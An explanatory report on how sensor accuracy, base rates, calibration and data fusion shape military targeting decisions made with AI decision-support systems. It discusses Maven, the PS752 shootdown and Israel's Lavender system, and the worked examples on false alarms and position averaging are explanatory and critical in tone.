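# How sensor and information quality shape military decisions made with AI decision support

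## What commanders need from information and what AI decision support does with it

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to process information and offer assessments or recommendations to a person, who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to find objects in satellite and drone images, combine reports from many sources on one map, and suggest which unit could act on them. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. With decision support, a person still approves the attack, but the quality of the information limits how sound that approval can be.

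Commanders acted on wrong, outdated and incomplete information long before AI. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 among the mistakes that large staffs and rigorous procedures did not prevent. Decision-support software is also old. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Machine-learning systems work from statistical patterns in large collections of past data. Their output therefore depends on their training data as well as current readings, and a fault in either can make it wrong.

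### One vehicle and what must be known about it

Suppose that a satellite passes over a valley and software marks an object beside a road as a mobile missile launcher. Before a commander may order an attack, someone has to establish what the object is, where it is, whether both answers still hold, and who else is there. The object might be a decoy, a timber lorry of roughly the same shape, or a launcher that belongs to a friendly army. Its position has to be accurate enough for the weapon that will hit it. Launchers move, so a position recorded this morning may be out of date by noon. The people nearby may include civilians and the commander's own troops. Verification is the check, before an attack, that a target is what the staff believes it to be. The software's mark helps establish the type of vehicle and its position, but it does very little to establish whether the object is a decoy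 or friendly, whether it is still there, or who is nearby.

How far a commander can rely on a piece of information depends on several qualities that are easily confused. Accuracy is how close the information is to the truth, while precision is how detailed it is. A position given to the nearest metre looks trustworthy even when it is 300 metres off. Completeness is how fully the information covers what matters to the decision. A perfect image of a launcher can leave out the family in the house behind it. Currency is whether the information still describes the situation. Provenance is the record of where the information came from, when, and how people or software altered it along the way. It can show that two reports that seem to confirm each other both come from the same intercepted call.

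Improving one of these qualities can make another worse. A second satellite pass might make the identification more accurate, but by the time the new image arrives, the launcher may be under a bridge ten kilometres away.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, sets out the four levels that US Army doctrine places between a sensor reading and a commander's judgement. Data are unprocessed observations, such as a patch of bright pixels. Put in context, they become information, such as a launcher at a particular grid reference at ten past six. Analysing what that means for the operation produces knowledge, for instance that the launcher can reach a certain bridge. Understanding comes when the commander grasps how the parts of the situation relate well enough to act. If the pixels are mislabelled, the error carries through every later level and becomes harder to spot,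 because the report that reaches the commander mentions the bridge but not the pixels.

### What more observation can settle

More sensor data would reduce some of a commander's uncertainty, but not all of it. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle type or matching a signal to a known transmitter, has a right answer, and more data and processing power often help to find it. Mysteries involve intent, deception, shifting priorities and the enemy's adaptation. More data do not automatically solve them, and even afterwards it can be hard to tell whether anyone had the solution.

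CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. How far the launcher can drive in twenty minutes depends on roads and engine power, but whether its crew intends to fire tonight is part of the question "What will the enemy do?", and CSET says no system can fully eliminate the uncertainty in answering it. That uncertainty is greater because records of actual combat are scarce and are skewed by where sensors happened to be and by the enemy's efforts to deceive them.

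A model's descriptions are easier to check than its forecasts or recommendations. A person can look at an image to check whether an object labeled as a tank is one, but there is nothing yet to compare with a forecast of an enemy plan or a recommended course of action. The outcome is weak evidence too, because, as Pfaff points out, a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Extra information can even widen the range of plausible probabilities. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort AI decision support into systems that describe, predict and prescribe, but many real systems do all three. A user who has learned to trust a product's descriptions may therefore also trust its forecasts, although success at spotting vehicles doesn't show that it forecasts well.

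The line between puzzles and questions of intent is not always clear, though. When the enemy builds decoys, identifying an object is no longer purely a puzzle, because the answer depends partly on what the enemy wants the satellite to show.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Analysts could not keep up with the footage. By 2019, drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of it, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner. "Maven" alone still refers to the wider programme, including the models that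 recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays those models' detections and much else.

Much of the system's development took place in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, during the Scarlet Dragon series of exercises. The corps' first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report, but by 2022 the system was central to how the corps handled targets.

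The fullest public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, which CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The data sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and many need converting before they can be combined.

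A user sees a map, while computer-vision models search live satellite or drone feeds and draw a yellow box around each potential target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects one of these detections and compares nearby weapons and aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank the candidates. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effects through the sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Language models, added later, let users ask the system questions in ordinary English. CSIS based its account on demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents, and it describes the system's functions well but gives no figures on how often the detections are wrong.

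Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. A May 2024 contract was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The Pentagon official James Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley told the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the Coast Guard's plans also include the system (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).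 These user counts include people who do not work on targets, because the platform now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

Other armed forces have comparable tools. Ukraine uses a system called Delta, Israel uses Gospel and Lavender, and some NATO allies work on the Maven Smart System itself. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco caution that the national systems differ substantially, so a finding about one is at most weak evidence about another.

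### From the sensor to the strike and after

People make some of the most important choices about information before any sensor has found anything. The US Army's targeting cycle has four phases (decide, detect, deliver, assess). In the "decide" phase, as Pfaff describes it, the commander sets objectives and the staff prepares three documents. The high-payoff target list names the enemy systems most worth hitting, the target selection standards set the criteria a detection must meet to count as a target, and the attack guidance matrix specifies how and when to engage each kind of target. A military lawyer reviews the work. A commander who wants to require fresh or corroborated information would do so in the target selection standards.

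The next step is sensing. The intelligence officer leads the effort to direct satellites, drones and listening equipment towards the places that matter, and these collect images, radar returns and intercepts. The choice of where to look also determines what information the later steps will lack.

Maven has used AI for identification longer than for any other step. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* (Chabrier-Montijo, 2023) describes this step from the perspective of a targeting officer in the corps. After a satellite pass, computer-vision models search the image for classes of equipment such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Their detections appear in the Maven Smart System for the whole staff at once. Image analysts accept or reject the detections, and developers use those decisions to improve the models. An analyst who accepts a wrong label therefore harms both the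 target list and, later, the model.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors or sources into one estimate. It usually produces a track, which is a running record of one object's position, movement and presumed identity. Software does most of this work, since no person could match thousands of reports by hand. Pfaff compares the record to a bucket that holds everything known about an object. If reports on two objects are put in the same bucket by mistake, every later report makes the error look better supported.

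Storage matters because many attacks do not begin with a fresh detection. Doctrine separates deliberate targets, which staffs develop over time and assign weapons to in advance, from dynamic targets, which turn up unexpectedly. The launcher in the valley is dynamic. Buildings are more often deliberate targets, and planners take them from a target database, the official record of sites and their military classification. An entry can remain unchanged after the facts have changed, which is the issue in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

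The next step is recommendation. In the corps' practice, the artillery intelligence officer and the analysts check each detection against the commander's three documents. They send detections that pass this check to Target Workbench, part of the Maven Smart System, where they receive a priority. Software can then propose which unit should fire. A person compares the options but sees only those that the software has ranked.

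The commander has the authority to approve engaging a target and may delegate it to someone else, depending on the rules of engagement and the pace of operations. Once a person has approved, the Maven Smart System automatically passes the target data and the fire order to the artillery's own control system, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain, so nobody has to retype coordinates. This removes a common source of error, but also a chance for a second person to catch one. In a January 2023 exercise that Chabrier-Montijo describes, the corps sent targets this way to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. The corps also published a track through an air operations centre for a B-52, which dropped live bombs in North Carolina.

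The last step of the cycle is assessment, in which the intelligence officer leads a study of the physical damage, whether the target still functions, and the effect on the larger system it belonged to. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the Maven Smart System can store the results. The staff uses these results in the next round of decisions, so if an assessment records a destroyed lorry as a destroyed launcher, the staff will plan for one launcher fewer than the enemy has.

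### Reliability, latency and accountability

At each of these steps one can ask what happens to reliability, to latency and to accountability.

Reliability can be measured exactly, at least for identification. The detection rate is the share of real objects of a given kind that a system reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly reports as that kind. To judge how likely it is that the object in the yellow box is a launcher, a commander also needs the base rate, which is how common launchers are among everything the satellite observes. Where launchers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false boxes than true ones. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 in 100 of the objects it labels with 80 per cent confidence are labelled correctly.

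All such figures are specific to the conditions in which they were measured. Soldiers told Probasco that an algorithm's performance fell when the weather shifted, and they had to work with the developers to improve it. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's image models at the time, has claimed that the models match or exceed human performance. That may well be true on average, but without the rates and the conditions, nobody can use it to estimate the odds that the models have correctly identified a particular vehicle in a particular valley.

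Latency is the time between an observation and the action based on it. The US cycle for planning deliberate air strikes notionally takes 72 hours, and in the timetable that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reproduce, the stage for developing and nominating targets ends 36 hours before the missions begin. AI can cut processing time, but an answer based on an old database entry will still be out of date.

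Accountability concerns who can answer for the result, and a person's involvement does not fully settle that question. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that a human "in" or "on" the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of judgement, because several people and several interlinked systems have usually shaped the choice before it reaches the person who approves it. They worry that people will approve decisions without scrutinising them. A related danger is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. To decide afterwards whether an officer did that, an inquiry would need to know what the system displayed, what other evidence the officer could have consulted, and where each item came from.

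## How a sensor reading becomes an identification

The yellow box around the launcher in the valley could mean that a vehicle is there (detection), that the vehicle is a missile launcher (recognition), or that it is a particular model of launcher (identification). Each step needs a sharper image than the one before, and a single label on the box doesn't show which of these claims the image can support.

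### What an image or a radar return can support

In 1958 the American scientist John Johnson worked out a rule for how much detail an observer needs at each step. It measures detail in cycles, the number of pairs of dark and light stripes the sensor could separate if they were painted across the narrowest side of a vehicle. Leachtenauer gives a later version of these Johnson criteria from the US Army's night-vision laboratory. An observer needs about 1 cycle to detect a military vehicle, 4 to recognise its type (tank, armoured personnel carrier or truck) and 6.4 to identify the model. Those numbers are for succeeding about half the time, and a 90 per cent success rate takes about 1.75 times as many cycles.

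In a digital image, each cycle takes up at least two pixels. Detecting a three-metre-wide launcher from above therefore requires pixels no larger than about 1.5 metres on the ground, recognising it about 38 centimetres, and identifying it about 23 centimetres. Identifying the launcher's model correctly 90 per cent of the time would require pixels of 13 centimetres. An image with half-metre pixels would show that a vehicle is there, but the chance of telling its type would be below 50 per cent.

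The Johnson criteria are only a rough guide. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the original version as outdated because later models also account for weather, the content of the scene and the placement of the object. The criteria also describe what people can make out on a display, and software may do better or worse with the same pixels. For whole images, analysts use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which grades an image from 0 to 9 by the tasks someone can perform with it. The grade depends on more than resolution, so a hazy image with small pixels can rate lower than a clear one with larger pixels.

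With the same lens, a vehicle that fills 6.4 cycles at ten kilometres fills only 3.2 at twenty, which is too few even to recognise its type reliably. A satellite that looks sideways rather than straight down sees the target from farther away, through more air, and from a side that may look quite different. Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, lists low sun, steep viewing angles and heavy cloud among the conditions that make vehicles hard for both people and machines to detect. Radar and infrared sensors can see through some cloud. A camouflage net breaks up the outline that the observer is trying to match, however small the pixels are.

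To find a launcher, the sensor has to cover the right area, nothing may block the line of sight, and someone has to look at the right part of the image and be able to make the launcher out. If each of these four conditions has a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is about 66 per cent. Software helps a great deal with searching images because it can check every part of every one, but it can't find a launcher hidden under a bridge. A detection rate measured only on images in which a launcher is visible excludes hidden launchers, so it will be higher than the share of all launchers that the system finds in the field.

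The level of detail an identification needs depends on its purpose. Pierson (2026) was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that interprets satellite images, and points out in *Sensing the Threat* that for analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank or a truck. Targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian-designed tanks, and a mistake can have legal and escalatory consequences. Even a correct model identification may not establish whose vehicle it is, since both armies in the Russia–Ukraine war use T-72s.

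A radar measures an object's distance by how long the echo takes to return, and its heading and speed by comparing successive echoes. The strength of the echo gives a rough idea of the object's size. An air-defence radar can therefore track an aircraft very precisely while its operator remains unsure whether it is a bomber or an airliner.

### Missed launchers and false alarms

Recognition software usually computes a score for each object and reports the object as a launcher if the score passes a threshold that people have chosen. With a low threshold, the software reports nearly all the launchers, but also many lorries. Raising the threshold removes lorries from the list, along with some launchers. As long as the scores of launchers and lorries overlap, no threshold can prevent both missed launchers and false alarms. A better sensor or model can reduce the overlap, which moving the threshold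 can't do.

The number of false alarms a commander sees also depends on the base rate. Suppose satellite images show 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, a base rate of 1 per cent. Software with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent reports 90 of the launchers. It also reports 5 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 reports are right, or about 15 per cent.

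In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the share of reports that are right is

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The same sum is easier to follow in odds. Before any report, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. A report multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. That makes 18 to 99, or about 15 per cent again. The multiplier describes the software, but the starting odds describe the place, and someone who knows only the software's rates can't work out how far to trust a report. (A report from a second sensor can multiply the odds again, provided that its errors are independent of the first sensor's.)

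The table shows how the result changes with a stricter threshold, and with the original threshold in a place where launchers are common. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Case | Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Launchers missed | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
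| Stricter threshold | 100 | 70% | 0.5% | 70 | about 50 | 30 | 59% |
| Launcher assembly area | 2,000 | 90% | 5% | 1,800 | 400 | 200 | 82% |

To make nine in ten reports correct in the original example without missing any more launchers, the developers would have to cut false reports from 495 to 10, which means lowering the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

When the object being sought is rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how well the software classifies everything else. In the original example, the software classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, including the 9,405 ordinary vehicles that it does not report as launchers, so its developers could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy. A program that never reported a launcher would score 99 per cent. A commander needs to know what share of the reports are right, what share of the launchers the software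 finds, and in what conditions both were measured.

Whether 15 per cent is too low depends on how the reports are used. If they go to image analysts, the analysts examine 585 vehicles instead of 10,000, and 90 of the 100 launchers are among them. If the same reports went straight to the artillery, more than five in six strikes would hit something other than a launcher. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for searching and a much higher one for anything that leads to an attack.

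Pierson argues for the first of these uses, in which software makes the first pass over all images by default and people concentrate on interpretation and judgement. The worked example supports that argument as long as people check the software's results. Pierson also complains, with some justification, that intelligence agencies hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts. Analysts also miss launchers and raise false alarms, and the base rate affects their reports in the same way. But a fair comparison needs both error rates for AI and for analysts, measured on the same images, and such comparisons are rarely public.

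### Conditions that the training data did not cover

The rates, which the example has so far treated as fixed, hold only to the extent that conditions in the field resemble the images on which developers measured them. Recognition software learns whatever regularities separate launchers from other things in its training images. These include features of the launcher, such as the shape of its launch tubes, and features of the setting, such as sandy ground or the length of the shadows. If all the training images of launchers came from deserts, the software may well do worse at recognizing the same launcher in a forest.

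A US Air Force test, which Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021, shows how far accuracy can drop. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports that engineers first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor with a slanted view, which was searching for one surface-to-surface missile. They then switched to a second sensor, which was searching for several missiles from nearly straight above. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, though its confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

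The test is good evidence that such failures happen, but weak evidence of how often. Simpson gave approximate figures for one experimental program and did not say how many images they covered. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles also all changed at once, so readers cannot tell from the published account which change caused the failure.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls software "brittle" when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, and traces this to training data with too many images from one vantage point. Developers of driverless cars can fill such a gap by driving around and taking more pictures, but armed forces often can't, because nobody has thousands of pictures of a Chinese missile launcher from every angle and in every season. Some developers generate artificial images instead, but the software then depends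 on how closely those images match the real thing.

Secrecy makes the shortage worse. According to Pierson, classification rules often keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model after an enemy changes its equipment or camouflage. Procurement rules can also freeze a model at the version officials approved, while the vehicles it is supposed to recognise keep changing. Pierson also stresses the value of negative examples, meaning images of things that are not targets. If the test set contains hundreds of family cars but few timber lorries, the measured false-alarm rate will look low even if the model often mistakes lorries for targets, and the commander will learn of the problem only in the field.

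The Air Force program was wrong and also poorly calibrated, because its stated confidence gave no hint of its errors. A program that was right 25 per cent of the time and reported 25 per cent confidence would still be of some use, because a commander would know to look for other evidence. If it reported 90 per cent instead, the commander would have a reason to stop looking.

Recognition software can report high confidence in a wrong identification for at least two reasons. First, many programs divide their confidence among a fixed list of categories. If the list contains only tanks, launchers and trucks, the software has to label a combine harvester as one of them, and it can give that label a high score. Second, the base rate can change, meaning that the target is more or less common in use than it was in testing. Suppose that the developers tested the launcher software on equal numbers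 of launchers and other vehicles. With a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about 95 per cent of its launcher reports would have been right, and the developers might reasonably have set the confidence figure to match. Where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the software would still report about 95 per cent confidence, but with the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 15 per cent of its launcher reports would be right.

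Developers can measure calibration by grouping test images by the software's confidence score and counting how many in each group it identified correctly, then adjust the scores to match. The adjustment is valid for conditions like those of the test, so developers need to repeat it when the season, the sensor or the enemy's equipment changes. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* describes work by the US Army Research Laboratory and partner universities on networks meant to give high scores only when they are likely to be right, but it gives no measure of how well this works. Even well-calibrated scores need rules for their use. Pierson finds that US intelligence has little doctrine for handling them, which leaves it unclear what an officer should do differently at 70 per cent than at 90.

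### Published figures for Maven

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. The training data emphasised deserts, and Maven's success rate fell in other terrain.

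The summary doesn't explain what "60 per cent of the time" means. If it is a detection rate, the software missed 40 of every 100 real objects and raised an unknown number of false alarms, so a commander would search harder. A commander would instead doubt each yellow box more if the figure is the share of reports that were right, because 40 of every 100 boxes were then wrong, and the number of missed objects is unknown. Trained analysts failed about one time in six on the same tests, so having a person check a box lowers the risk of error but doesn't remove it.

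Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the project's first algorithm, sent to the Middle East in December 2017, reached about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its combat trials. This earlier figure is higher, but the algorithm sorted drone video into people, vehicles and types of building, which is much easier than naming military equipment in a satellite image. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Maven got worse.

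NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the agency's website, repeats its director's claim that its AI matches or exceeds human performance, again without giving a number. That claim and the Bloomberg figures may both be true if they refer to different models, tasks or dates. The Bloomberg figures are a poor estimate of how Maven performs today because they are more than two years old and developers have since retrained the models on a great deal of data.

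No published accuracy figures for Maven from 2025 or 2026 have been found, though officials and contractors have released other numbers. *The Maven Program*, a web page by the contractor Everforth ECS, quotes the NGA's director as saying in 2025 that the models' latency had improved by 80 per cent and that the number of users had more than quadrupled in a little over a year. MeriTalk (2025) reported a $28 million contract to give more NGA analysts access to the Maven Smart System. CSIS credits the platform with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and judges that it can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour. Outsiders can't test that judgement without an error rate. At that pace, mistakes in 1 per cent of approved targets would mean about ten wrong strikes in a day.

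The NGA has started a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models, which is supposed to set a government standard for assessing their robustness and reliability. If the agency published the pilot's detection and false-alarm rates by terrain and sensor, even if rounded, outsiders could at last estimate how often the models' detections are correct.

### A misaligned radar and flight PS752

All of this assumes that the sensor is working properly. On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that US forces used, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. The unit operated a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries radars and missiles. No AI involvement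 has been reported, but the case shows how a faulty reading can affect every later step.

Iran's civil aviation authority attributed the misidentification to a misaligned radar. Its initial report put the error at 107 degrees, as reported in Janes (Binnie, 2020), and the final report of March 2021 put it at 105. A mobile radar measures an aircraft's direction relative to the vehicle that carries it. Converting this to a compass direction requires the vehicle's heading, which the crew may have to set again after a shutdown. If that heading is off by 105 degrees, every direction on the screen is too, while distance, height and speed remain correct. The airliner came from the airport to the south-east, but on the screen it would have approached from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. According to Iran, the operator then failed to reach the command centre and fired without permission.

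Two Canadian bodies examined this account because 55 Canadian citizens were among the dead. The Transportation Safety Board had only limited access to Iran's investigation. In *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021), speaking for the board, called the misalignment a plausible explanation for which Iran had provided no evidence. Iran's report did not describe how the misalignment happened, what the crew did to check the calibration, or how the operator was able to fire without approval.

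*The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Global Affairs Canada, 2021) presents the findings of a government forensic team that could also use classified intelligence. The team judged it likely that the radar was misaligned, because the unit's technical specifications and other information fitted that explanation. It was much less convinced by Iran's account of how this happened. Iran said the error arose when the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres shortly before five in the morning, but such a short drive does not normally require a new alignment. Iran also said the unit then stayed on standby for more than an hour, which the team found hard to believe on a night when air defences were at their highest level of alert.

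The team concluded that the misalignment alone should not have led to the shooting. It did not affect the aircraft's apparent height or speed, and a climbing airliner behaves differently from an incoming cruise missile. However, the team could not establish how precisely this unit displayed height. Nine other flights had left the same airport that morning, eight of them after Iran's missile launch. The unit was probably operating for about six hours, during which departing airliners would have appeared in the wrong place on its screen. Its command, which should have had a wider picture of the air traffic, ought to have noticed the mismatch and removed the operator until the problem was fixed. The team called this a failure of command and control.

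Every reading from the radar was wrong by the same angle, so more readings would not have revealed the error. Comparing the readings with the paths of scheduled flights from a known runway could have revealed it, and there were several chances to do so. The unit's system for telling civil from hostile aircraft may not have worked either. Experts told the team that the electronic query system on Russian-made units may use a different radio band from the one airliners answer on, in which case an airliner's failure to reply would not be evidence that it was hostile.

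The operator's expectations probably played a part as well. The head of the Guard's aerospace force said afterwards that the air-defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned all units, although no American strike came. Most large objects in the sky next to an international airport are airliners, but an operator who has just heard several such warnings may start out believing that a missile is much more likely than usual.

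Iran has not released the unit's recorders, and Canada has not released its classified evidence, so the misalignment is likely but unconfirmed. Canada judged it likely despite having good reason to distrust Iran's account. How the misalignment arose is still uncertain.

### Identifying people from their data

Identifying a person as a member of an armed group is harder to check than identifying a vehicle, because membership isn't visible in an image. Software looks for patterns in phone records, contacts and movements that resemble those of known members. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe an early American example, the National Security Agency's Skynet. It reportedly processed call and location data from Pakistan's mobile phone network and gave each person a score, with high scores for suspected couriers of terrorist organisations. The scores were one of the inputs used for drone strikes.

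A threshold then turns the score into a category. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case from an organisation that monitors civilian harm, an army counts everyone who scores seven or more out of ten as an enemy fighter. A man named Christo scores seven because of his social media contacts, six phone calls and several trips past a military base. A fighter's brother or a baker with military customers would likely show the same pattern. The base-rate problem applies here too, since most towns have far more relatives, neighbours and tradesmen than fighters.

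The best-known real case is Lavender, an Israeli system. Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets. The accounts rest on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a short summary of press reports, gives their number as six.

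These officers said the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Abraham, the figure came from a manual check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists.

This 10 per cent is the share of reports that were wrong, so it already includes the effect of the base rate, unlike the 5 per cent false-alarm rate in the launcher example. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake. Gaza had roughly a million adults, so a false-alarm rate below 0.4 per cent would have produced that many errors, and a rate of 5 per cent would have produced about 50,000. Lavender may therefore have been quite precise by the usual standards of recognition software, but it would still have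 put thousands of the wrong people on a list for killing.

The sample has other limits. It included only people whom the system had marked, so it could not show how many militants the system missed. The staff who checked it presumably relied on intelligence records, and any errors in those records would have made the check wrong too. The result applied to the threshold in use at the time, and a lower threshold would have brought in more doubtful cases. Affiliation is also a broader category than fighter. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the system occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. The figure also covers only group membership, so it cannot be used to tell whether the person carrying the phone on a given night is the one whom the software scored.

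A careful review of each case could have caught many of these mistakes. In the same passage, one officer describes spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. That check would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but it would pass nearly every man. The officer describes the human role as a "rubber stamp", and the army did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind a marking.

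The Israeli military disputes this. It told reporters the computer-generated information is only advisory and people make the key targeting decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also denied using AI to identify terrorists, as Sumability reports, and said it reviews targets carefully before each strike, but it did not deny that Lavender exists.

The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. A list can be advisory under the rules and still determine who is attacked if officers spend only 20 seconds on each name. The denial that the military uses AI to identify terrorists is harder to reconcile with the officers' testimony, unless it means that a person formally makes the identification. Several officers with direct knowledge gave specific and consistent details, which lends their account some credibility, but they are anonymous, and no outsider has examined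 the sample behind the 10 per cent figure. The Israeli military could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how it drew the sample, where it set the threshold and how long its reviews took.

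## How several sources are combined into one picture

Within an hour, the launcher in the valley might appear in a satellite image, a drone's video and ground radar echoes, and a listening post might pick up its crew's radio. The commander wants one symbol on the map, with a position, a direction of travel and an identity. Software produces that symbol in four steps. It aligns the reports in time and position, decides which ones describe the same object, combines their estimates, and updates the object's track. A mistake in any step is hard to spot on the map because the symbol looks like any other.

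### Aligning the reports

A launcher driving at 36 kilometres per hour covers ten metres every second. Two accurate reports taken thirty seconds apart would place it at points 300 metres apart, and software that ignored the time difference could show two launchers. The usual remedy is to move the older position forward along the vehicle's expected path to the time of the newer report. This works only if the time stamps are right, because a sensor clock that is five seconds off shifts the launcher's estimated position by 50 metres.

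Sensors also deliver data at very different rates. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that reads its motion sensors up to 1,000 times a second, detects objects in its video about 30 times a second, and updates its three-dimensional map about twice a second. The range is far wider for a military picture, since a satellite may pass only a few times a day.

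The software also has to convert positions into the same map coordinates, because a radar measures distance and direction from its own vehicle, while a satellite image gives a row and column of pixels. If the radar's heading is wrong by one degree, an object ten kilometres away appears on the map about 175 metres to the side of its true position. As in the PS752 case, more readings from the same radar do not correct the error.

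### Combining two positions

Suppose that, after alignment, the radar report puts the launcher 1,000 metres past a bridge and the drone report puts it at 1,100 metres. The radar's typical error is 100 metres and the drone's is 50. (Typical error here means the standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of readings fall within it.) A plain average would give the worse sensor as much influence as the better one. The standard rule instead weights each report by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error. With *x* for position and *s* for typical error, the combined estimate is

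*x* = (*x*₁/*s*₁² + *x*₂/*s*₂²) / (1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂²),

and its own typical error follows from

1/*s*² = 1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂².

The radar's weight is 1/100² = 0.0001 and the drone's is 1/50² = 0.0004, so the drone counts four times as much. The combined position is 1,080 metres past the bridge. The weights add up to 0.0005, so the variance of the combined position is 1/0.0005 = 2,000 square metres and its standard deviation is about 45 metres.

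The combined estimate is more accurate than either report alone, but adding the radar reduces the drone's error only from 50 metres to 45. It would take four independent radar reports to match one from the drone. This weighting minimises the expected squared error, but only if the sensors' errors are independent, average out to zero and are as large as the manufacturers say.

### Updating the track

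The Kalman filter repeats this rule over time. Between reports, it predicts where the object has gone and increases the estimated error to allow for whatever may have changed. When a report arrives, the filter averages it with the prediction, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, as if the prediction were a report from another sensor.

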